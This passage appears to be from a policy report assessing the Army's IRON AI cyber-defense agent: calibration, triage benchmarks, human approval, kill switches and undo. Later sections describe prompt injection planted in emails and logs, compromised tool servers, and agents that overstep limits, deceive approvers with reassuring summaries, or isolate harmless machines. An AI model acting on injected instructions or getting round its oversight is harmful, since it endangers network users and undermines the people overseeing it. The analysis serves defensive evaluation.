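Begimher and colleagues also gave detection far more weight than avoiding false alarms, partly because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct harm to security. That is reasonable for an agent that writes reports, but false alarms should count for more when an agent isolates computers, because each one interrupts somebody's work. The agent they tested was weakest on suspected malicious files running on a machine, where it dismissed only 47.8 percent of the harmless cases, probably because its logs recorded little of what happened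 inside the machine. IRON could do better on Army laptops, since Defender records much of that activity.

### Whether 90 percent means 90 percent

The rule depends on the true probability of an attack, but IRON will have only its own estimate. An agent is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens, so that 90 percent of the alerts it rates at 90 percent confidence are real attacks. Suppose IRON reports 95 percent confidence that an intruder controls the command server, but alerts with that score are real only 60 percent of the time. The score would pass the 80 percent threshold, so IRON would isolate the server, with an average loss of 80 (0.4 × 200), compared with 30 (0.6 × 50) for waiting.

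Expected calibration error is a common measure of calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that testers group predictions by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share that was right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An agent can have a low error and still be unable to separate real alarms from false ones. In the example with a million events, an agent that gave every alarm a 9 percent chance of being real would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help an analyst decide which alarm to look at first.

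Language models are often badly calibrated. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercial models on a range of tasks and found them most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern would be a problem for IRON because it is supposed to handle the alerts that simpler tools could not settle. Overconfidence on hard alerts and underconfidence on easy ones could also partly cancel out in an average, so the Army would have to check the hard alerts separately.

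Models also favor their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), six open-weight models were up to 26 percent more confident in an answer they had given than in the identical answer from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if a user had written it reduced the overconfidence without retraining. IRON's builders could do the same by having the model rate its conclusion as though an analyst had proposed it.

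Those experiments concern answers to questions, but an agent also chooses which evidence to collect, and its tools can affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports severe overconfidence in agents that gather noisy information, for example by searching the web, and less overconfidence in agents that can verify their work, for example by running code. Searching Army logs is probably closer to searching the web, because many of the results are irrelevant. Using Tychon to check whether a particular file exists on a laptop is closer to verification.

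Stated confidence can still be useful for ranking. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' confidence exceeded their success rate with all three methods of eliciting it, but higher scores tended to go with better results. The scores need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. If 60 percent of the alerts scored at 95 percent prove real, the software can convert a score of 95 to 60.

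Such a correction holds only while conditions stay similar. If attacks became ten times more common at the start of a war, the Army's peacetime correction would make IRON too cautious. A new AI model would also need a new correction. Another approach is to train agents to estimate their own chances of success, but *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier training of this kind covered single answers, not success at long tasks.

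### How accurately agents sort alerts

Agents can score very well on small sets of alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues from Concordia University and Canada's defense research agency gave several models 100 alerts, half of them real. GPT-5 classified 98 correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96. On another 35 alerts, five of them real, GPT-5's only mistake was missing an attack.

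GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 80 harmless alerts in the two sets, but a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of almost 4 percent. At that rate, if one alert in 100 were real, GPT-5 would raise about four false alarms for every attack it caught. Testers would need thousands of harmless alerts to find out whether it was accurate enough to isolate a server.

A larger test gave much worse results at first. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity through security software and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from attacks. An agent saw one alert at a time and had to search for the rest of the evidence itself. The team tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with five common ways of organizing an agent's work. Every version missed at least 40.4 percent of the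 attacks.

The investigation records showed that this happened because agents often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they might have searched in the wrong place. One version dismissed 98.6 percent of attacks when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search found something. Asking agents to review their own decisions made the results worse. In one version, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

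Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among three agents. One investigates and proposes a verdict, a second looks for weaknesses in the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the other designs do. It missed 3.1 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

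One case illustrates the calibration problem. An email account had seven successful logins from the same internal address within three minutes. The first agent was 95 percent confident that this was an attack. The second pointed out that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and the third correctly dismissed the alert. A system that acted whenever the first agent's confidence passed 80 percent would have interrupted an innocent user.

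The next table applies the error rates from these tests to a network where one alert in 100 is an attack. The last column is a calculation that assumes the rates would stay the same on that network.

| Agent | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that were real in the test | Share if one alert in 100 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services' agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 97% | 27% | 84% | 4% |
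| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | 97% | 1.2% | 95% | 45% |
| Simplest of the five common designs (Tsegai and colleagues) | 60% | 0.1% | 99% | 86% |

The simplest design missed the most attacks of the three but would come closest to qualifying for server isolation, because its published scores imply only one false alarm, though one is too few to give a dependable rate. An agent that misses many attacks can reasonably act alone on the few cases it is sure about if people or another system examine the rest, but it would be a poor choice for deciding which alerts can go unread.

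AIDA's results also have limits. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning against a website, and AIDA missed all three alerts from another kind. In a second recording with different attacks, it caught 95 percent of the attack alerts, which made up about 6 percent of the 337 alerts sampled. Replacing GPT-4.1 with a small open-weight model gave equally good results on 300 alerts, but several larger models did much worse. AIDA's designers recommend human review for high-impact decisions.

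### Investigating and repairing

Newer models are good at answering questions about an attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on a public training exercise from the software company Splunk, with 31 scored questions about two attacks on a fictional company. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 percent of the points, two versions of GPT-5.6 earned 92.1 and 91.4 percent, and Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4 percent. The exercise is from 2017, and some models could answer many of the questions without seeing the data, presumably because they had seen the answers in training. For 23 of the questions, the agents also received background from earlier ones.

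For comparison, GPT-5 had the top score, 56.2 percent, when Microsoft introduced its own investigation test in October 2025, according to SC Media. Microsoft (2025) generates that test's questions from graphs that link alerts to the accounts and machines involved, which makes guessing harder. The two tests are too different for the gap between their scores to measure progress.

Finding attacks without a list of questions is harder. In April 2026 the security vendor Simbian gave models records of 105 attack procedures and told them to find the attackers and their methods. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 46 percent, below Simbian's pass mark of 50, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*. Its score ranged from 63 percent on one type of activity to 25 percent on another, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found only about 2 percent, often because they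 stopped too early (Security Today, 2026). IRON will start from alerts, so its task should be easier than this but harder than answering prepared questions.

AI models are worse at planning repairs than at detecting problems. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models disk copies and alerts from ten hacked cloud servers and asked them to report what had happened and write a repair plan. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4 percent. No model found every problem and planned a complete repair on any server. Models tended to propose the obvious first fix and omit the rest, and GPT-5.5 scored 34.7 points lower on planning than on detection.

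AI models graded those reports, and nobody carried out the plans. Still, the results suggest that IRON should isolate machines automatically before it repairs them automatically. One correct command can contain an intruder, but a repair that removes four of five hidden entry points leaves the intruder a way back in.

### Agents with the power to isolate

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes the test that most resembles Griffin. In each simulated incident, an attacker steals a password with a deceptive email and moves through a network while the agent reads logs, alerts and emails. The agent has 15 steps and can isolate a computer, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. Barnes ran four leading models from late 2025 through 40 incidents each.

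| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat. Their mistake was to act against harmless computers, domains or accounts as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted least often, which makes it look the most careful, but 72 percent of the incidents in which it acted included a wrong action, about the same as for DeepSeek 3.2. The models therefore differed more in how often they acted than in how well they chose their targets.

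These percentages are shares of incidents. About 70 percent of the models' individual actions were right, with roughly four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. Under the invented costs, that accuracy would justify blocking a laptop but not isolating a command server. Every simulated incident contained a real attack, whereas on an ordinary day an agent would have many more chances to act when there was no attack.

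The agents often acted without checking, and even the best model looked at trustworthy evidence about the target before only 54 percent of its actions. A simple safeguard could be for IRON to send an isolation command only after retrieving a record about that computer from a trusted source. A confidence threshold alone does not ensure this, because an agent can be very confident about a computer it has not examined.

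An attacker can also write some of the evidence. Barnes planted instructions in emails and logs. Those written to fit the situation worked best, influencing the agents' actions in 15 to 25 percent of incidents. A deceived agent might report high confidence in a false conclusion, in which case raising the confidence threshold would give little protection.

The test covers only one type of attack, in simulated records, and includes no human analysts for comparison. Its prompt lists every containment tool, which may have encouraged the agents to use those tools. Newer models may show more restraint, but their better investigation scores don't prove it, since the models in this test found the real attacker and still acted against the wrong targets.

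### Results from working security centers

Field studies mostly measure speed and usefulness. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security operations center and built an agent that collected evidence and drafted reports. Analysts used it voluntarily for the last four months and reused its output in more than 90 percent of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 percent of their time, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took manually.

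The agent could read data but not change anything, and analysts made every decision. The researchers did not run a controlled test of accuracy, so the reuse figure cannot show how often the agent was right. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* reports that a system of several agents at a telecommunications company cut the average times to detect and respond to threats by 40 percent, but this figure does not measure the system's error rate.

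*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 cyber-defense practitioners, reports that their concern shifts from false alarms to missed attacks as they delegate more to language models. Missed attacks may be harder to notice, because a user who is wrongly cut off by a false alarm will complain.

Military leaders have asked for figures too. Air Force Major Gabrielle Nesburg developed four agents that help plan cyber defense and compared them with manual planning at an event held by U.S. Cyber Command's AI task force. *Agentic AI Analysis from a CMIST National Security Fellow* (Weingartner, 2026) reports that the leaders she briefed were particularly interested in validation, human oversight and performance in real-world environments, but it gives no performance results.

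### What a test of IRON should measure

A credible test would report results separately for each response, because an overall accuracy figure could hide frequent mistakes on servers among thousands of easy decisions about laptops. For each response and threshold, the Army would need to know how many automatic actions were wrong, how many attacks IRON missed, and how long users were cut off. It should also check whether alerts scored at 90 percent were real about 90 percent of the time.

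Attacks should be about as rare among the alerts as they are on the Army's network. To show that IRON raises fewer than 25 false alarms per million events, testers would need about 120,000 harmless events without a false alarm. The Army's sensors probably record that many in a day. Analysts would have to check only the cases in which IRON would have acted, and testers would plant attacks to measure how many it missed.

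Some of the events should be deliberately misleading, with files that contain hidden instructions and healthy computers that appear to be hacked. The test should also count refusals, because an agent that declines to examine malicious software halfway through an incident has failed even if it has not harmed the network. Kassianik and colleagues recorded refusals by Claude Fable 5 in 5 of 93 runs of their defensive exercise. Army analysts and Defender's existing automation should handle the same alerts, so that the Army can tell whether IRON improves on them.

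*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design in which an updated model must pass a test showing that it still detects a minimum share of attacks before anyone deploys it. The design also sends a case to a person when the agent is very uncertain. For IRON, a maximum rate of wrong actions would matter as much as a minimum rate of detection.

A short pilot can answer some of these questions. Hundreds of brief laptop blocks would be enough to show whether more than 5 percent were justified, but server isolations are probably much rarer. If IRON proposed 20 and 18 were right, its measured accuracy would be 90 percent, though its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 70 percent, below the invented 80 percent threshold. The Army should then keep requiring approval for servers, even if the pilot looked successful.

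As of early December 2026, the Army has published no accuracy target or test result for IRON. DefenseScoop reports that IRON must "intelligently" distinguish real threats from false positives, but gives no numerical standard for success. The Army has a good reason to keep the exact thresholds secret, since an intruder who knew them could try to stay just below them. Publishing the share of IRON's automatic isolations that were mistakes would carry much less risk.

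## Can people supervise, stop and reverse agents that work faster than they do?

Even with carefully set thresholds, some of IRON's actions will be mistakes. The Army can guard against them by requiring human approval before IRON acts, and with a kill switch and an undo function. Approval works only if few decisions reach people, because one analyst can properly review about 8 to 50 proposed actions in a shift. The kill switch cannot reverse an action that has already taken effect. The undo function can reconnect a computer, but it cannot restore the time the user lost while it was disconnected.

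### How many approvals fit into a shift

The Army has not said how long it expects an approval to take. The closest figures are estimates of how long analysts need to investigate an alert. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) estimate 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. They based these numbers on their own experience in security operations and had senior practitioners check them. About 30 percent of that time goes to documentation, which IRON would mostly handle by filling in the ticket. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked with the security center of a large internet company, and their study of ten practitioners suggests that a high-severity alert takes 10 to 20 minutes.

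The table assumes that an analyst spends six hours of an eight-hour shift on reviews and the rest on handovers, breaks and other work.

| Alert behind the proposed action | Minutes per review | Reviews per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity (Casoria and colleagues, without documentation) | 7 | 51 |
| High severity (Li and colleagues, midpoint) | 15 | 24 |
| Medium severity (Casoria and colleagues, without documentation) | 21 | 17 |
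| High severity (Casoria and colleagues, without documentation) | 42 | 8 |

A small organization can manage even at the slower rates. Casoria and colleagues cite a median of about 100 alerts a day. Under their assumptions, about 21 of those need an analyst and take roughly seven hours in total, so one or two people could approve everything.

The Army's network is much larger. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a 95 percent threshold for isolating laptops left analysts with 170 decisions a day. At 15 minutes each, that is a day's work for seven analysts. If an administrator lowers the threshold to 80 percent, 100 decisions remain, which would occupy about four analysts. A short-staffed command would therefore have a reason unrelated to the agent's accuracy to lower the threshold. If it kept the 95 percent threshold with one analyst on duty, that analyst would have about two minutes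 for each decision.

AI assistants can speed up the reviews, but not by enough to change this conclusion. Casoria and colleagues assume a time saving of 25 percent, based on measurements from security work, which would raise the number of reviews per shift from 24 to 32. They also cite a trial in which experts were about 26 percent slower with AI on one response task.

### What reviewers miss

Alert fatigue, the loss of attention that follows a long run of false alarms, was a problem in security work well before language models. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 119 publications on AI remedies, including filtering, ranking and grouping alerts before analysts see them. IRON is a filter of this kind, but every approval it requests puts a case back in an analyst's queue.

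The case also comes back with a recommendation, and people tend to rely too much on automated advice, a habit researchers call automation bias. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, a study for Microsoft, which makes the agent, Bono (2025) measured the effect of this bias on 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdict and reasoning, and a control group did not. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue: a real attack labeled "harmless" and a harmless email labeled "malicious".

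Analysts who saw the false "harmless" label missed the attack 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the control group. Those who saw the false "malicious" label wrongly confirmed the email as malicious 54 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in the control group, a difference that could be chance. Bono concludes that analysts do not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They also spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails than the control group did, which supports that conclusion.

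A request to isolate a laptop resembles a "malicious" verdict, so the result is mildly reassuring for Griffin. But the analysts in the trial still accepted more than half of the planted false alarms, and they confirmed 88 percent of the correct "malicious" verdicts. If IRON proposed 100 isolations, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, analysts performing at those rates would approve about 70 of the right ones and 11 of the wrong ones. They would prevent nine mistakes and leave ten real intruders connected.

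Whether that is a good trade depends on the machine. In the earlier example of a command server, a wrong isolation meant a loss of 200 units and a delayed response a loss of 50, so review would prevent about 1,800 units of loss and add 500. For the brief laptop block, where the losses were 1 and 20, review would prevent 9 units of loss and add 200. An intruder whom an analyst mistakenly clears may also stay for weeks, which weakens the case for review even on servers.

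The trial is only a rough guide to isolation decisions. Each analyst saw one planted mistake of each kind and spent about two minutes per email. Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but the totals make sense only in minutes. Someone about to disconnect a headquarters would probably take longer, if the queue were short enough.

Military training may also help people resist wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within 7 or 10 seconds. The cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for members of the public of similar age and education, after adjustment for differences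 between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it appears from the number of trials to include cadets who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The study shows more clearly that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, although wrong advice carried that description as often as correct advice did. If IRON displays "97 percent confident" beside a request, analysts will probably check the request less closely, and a badly calibrated score would mislead both them and the agent.

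The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that check software, calls this step a form of "cognitive forcing" and summarizes earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance. In the same research, explanations helped when people could check them more easily than solve the problem alone, but could otherwise make over-reliance worse. For a decision about a server, IRON could show the analyst the raw records and ask for a judgment before revealing its own. This takes longer than reading a summary, so it suits a few serious decisions a day.

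Summaries are a weak basis for approval. Li and colleagues found that an AI tool already in use at the internet company reported a high success rate for its own investigations, but a manual audit confirmed only 64.7 percent. The rest often included plausible reports with wrong facts. Banstola and colleagues describe another study, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details, which an analyst who reads only the summary has no way to notice.

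The design of the approval screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If an analyst can approve an isolation with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse it, more mistakes will pass. Time pressure may also make mistakes more serious. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI help to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. They dropped a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments and corrected a mistake after right advice in 29. Time pressure did not make the switches from right to wrong more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

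People may have to approve agents' actions for years, far longer than the hour or so that experiments last. In almost all the interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, practitioners rated over-reliance the highest of five risks of language models. One manager said that when a tool works well, people skip a review because that is easier, then skip another, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. A few participants admitted they did not always check a model's output.

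The Army could measure this by planting known mistakes among IRON's requests, as Bono did, and counting how many the analysts catch. It could also have them review a sample of the alerts IRON dismissed, without seeing IRON's verdict. Bono's control group missed far fewer attacks than the analysts who saw a "harmless" label.

### What a kill switch can stop

The kill switch that DefenseScoop describes would halt pending higher-tier actions within seconds, but it may not stop a command that IRON has already sent. In the QNET attack, Defender took 26 seconds to complete an isolation after selecting it. A switch could cancel a command during those seconds only if it also reached the tool carrying out the command.

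How long people take to press the stop switch matters more than how fast the switch works. Suppose a faulty update causes IRON to isolate a healthy laptop every two seconds. The duty officer hears the first complaints after five minutes and takes another five to conclude that IRON is at fault, by which time it has isolated 300 laptops. IRON isolates two or three more if the switch takes five seconds to work, and 30 more if it takes a minute. A cap on automatic isolations would prevent most of the damage because it takes effect before anyone understands the problem.

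The switch would also be more dependable if it worked outside IRON, by withdrawing IRON's permissions at Defender and the firewalls. Those tools would then reject IRON's commands even if its software had failed or an intruder controlled it.

Stopping IRON during a real attack would weaken the network's defense. If it had been settling 40 cases an hour, analysts who took 15 minutes per case would need ten people working without breaks to replace it. Temporary firewall blocks would keep expiring, so an intruder whom IRON had blocked for an hour might get back in unnoticed. The Army should decide beforehand whether the switch freezes existing blocks or lets them run out. Defender's own automation would continue, leaving the network with roughly the protection it had before Griffin.

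That is true only if the Army keeps enough people who can work without the agent. Garrett quotes Capt. Brown saying that NimbusAI, ARCYBER's existing search tool, "empowers one analyst to act as many". A command that cut staff because of such gains would be short of analysts when the software stopped. Analysts' skills may also fade. One analyst in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* compared this danger to the loss of map reading and expected it to worsen over time.

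An attacker could exploit this by provoking false isolations until an officer stops IRON, then starting the real attack. Separate switches for each function would make this less effective, because the officer could, for example, stop isolations while IRON kept blocking traffic.

### What an undo function cannot restore

The undo function is meant to reverse the commands that IRON's agents send to tools such as Defender. It would work well for that, since an analyst can lift a firewall block or reconnect a laptop in moments. But it may not reverse the consequences of the lost connection.

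Suppose IRON mistakenly blocks traffic between a supply depot and a brigade headquarters for 40 minutes. When an analyst lifts the block, the delayed emails arrive, because mail servers keep trying to deliver them, and participants can restart a dropped video call. But if one of the emails warned a convoy about a closed bridge, and the convoy left 20 minutes earlier, the warning comes too late, even though the software would record a successful reversal.

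How long such a mistake lasts depends mostly on how soon someone notices it. An isolated user loses email and probably the web page for reporting faults, so the Army would need a staffed telephone line. If users take 40 minutes to get through, reversing the isolation faster would make little difference.

Reversing many actions at once can also undo the correct ones. If an agent isolated 300 laptops by mistake, an administrator would want to release them all, but if three of them really had an intruder, a mass release would reconnect the intruders too. Checking every laptop first, at seven minutes each, would take 35 hours. A reasonable compromise would be to immediately release the laptops that no other security tool had flagged and have analysts check the rest.

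A mistake can disable the means of repairing it. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to its Falcon security software, which runs deep inside Windows. The update made computers crash, and many crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows computers.

The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update. Many computers that had received it could not run long enough to download the correction, so technicians started them one at a time in a special repair mode and deleted the faulty file. On encrypted computers, they first had to find a recovery key. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 percent of its Windows sensors were running again.

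Although neither an attacker nor an AI agent caused the outage, it helps show which of IRON's actions can be reliably undone. Isolation is relatively safe because Defender stays connected to the isolated computer and can receive the command to release it. Patching is closer to the CrowdStrike case, because if a patch prevents a computer from starting, Defender cannot run on it to receive an undo command. IRON could reduce this risk by patching 50 laptops first and continuing with the others only after those had restarted normally. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases of this kind after the outage.

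### When the agents are the target

As Sok warned, vulnerable agents would enlarge the Army's attack surface, the set of points where an intruder could try to get in. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) explain why agents are hard to protect in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*. The four researchers work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point but do not write on the Army's behalf. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is examining as one stream of text and cannot dependably tell them apart. An intruder can therefore hide instructions in a file the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. The researchers cite a 2025 test, with participants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that defeated 12 published defenses with success rates above 90 percent.

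They also warn about the Model Context Protocol, which World Wide Technology's prototype will use. The protocol connects an agent to its tools through servers, and an intruder who takes over one of these servers can change what the agent reads and which tools it uses. Whether this makes the prototype insecure depends on how carefully the company sets up and guards each connection. Testers should attack those connections before IRON receives any real permissions.

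A compromised agent could misuse the safeguards, for example by writing a reassuring summary for the analyst who has to approve an action, or by using the undo function to reconnect a laptop that an intruder controls. Undo commands should therefore require an administrator's own login, which IRON cannot use.

An agent might also break its limits without an intruder's help, as agents did in the 2026 incidents at several AI companies. Sok called one of those incidents a "reality check". Eubank reported that none of ARCYBER's agents has strayed, but that covers the agents Task Force Lexington trains, not software from two outside companies. If one of IRON's agents got around its limits, a switch that cancels queued actions might not stop it, because the agent would no longer be sending its actions through the queue. Network barriers and permissions that the agent cannot change would be better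 protection.

### When waiting for a person does more harm

Waiting for human approval also carries risks. An analyst in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* argued that acting late is riskier than acting on a wrong classification. If a model locks an account by accident, the analyst said, "the admin can unlock it the next day". A manager in the same study worried about a model that isolates a critical server or blocks a legitimate partner. They can both be right because the analyst was considering the effect on a single user, while the manager was considering the effect on a whole business.

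Delays grow quickly when requests arrive together. Suppose IRON finds 12 hacked laptops at once and asks one analyst to approve each isolation. At 15 minutes per review, the analyst finishes the last one after three hours. CrowdStrike measured an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, so most of the intruders could have moved to other machines before the analyst opened their cases.

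People also overrule machines that are right. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. Dotterrer and colleagues say agents may avoid some errors that people make under stress. They describe a choice between deploying systems that an organization cannot adequately oversee and delaying while adversaries face no comparable constraint. The choice is less stark for Griffin because the Army can delay automation on servers without delaying it on laptops.

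Letting agents act without approval is easiest to justify when thousands of computers flood a service with requests. Course material from Tampere University describes these attacks as primary targets for automatic responses because of their scale and impact. Nobody could approve a block for each source, and operators can see within minutes whether the service has recovered. Brief blocks and the isolation of single laptops are also suitable without approval, provided the number of these actions is capped.

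Supervisors can check a sample of the actions afterwards. Li and colleagues did this with their own investigation system, which handled 53,849 real alerts over several months. Reviewers checked ten cases a day, 980 in all, and judged more than 96 percent of them successful. At 15 minutes each, ten reviews take two and a half hours. If the error rate jumped from 4 to 40 percent, the day's sample would contain about four failures, enough for someone to notice. But a sample that small would almost certainly miss a rare mistake on an important server.

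A 60-second warning before a serious action is too short for anyone to investigate an alert, which takes 10 to 20 minutes. But an operations officer who already knows that the affected server is being used to direct a convoy can object in five seconds. The warning should therefore go to the unit that uses the server as well as to a cyber analyst.

Approval beforehand works best for rare actions that could interrupt many people's work, such as isolating a command server or blocking an address across the whole network. With only a few such requests a day, analysts would have time to review each one properly and record their own judgment before seeing IRON's. The Army would also have to decide what happens when nobody answers. For example, after ten minutes IRON could block only the suspicious connection and leave the server running, which would hinder the intruder while the headquarters kept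 working.
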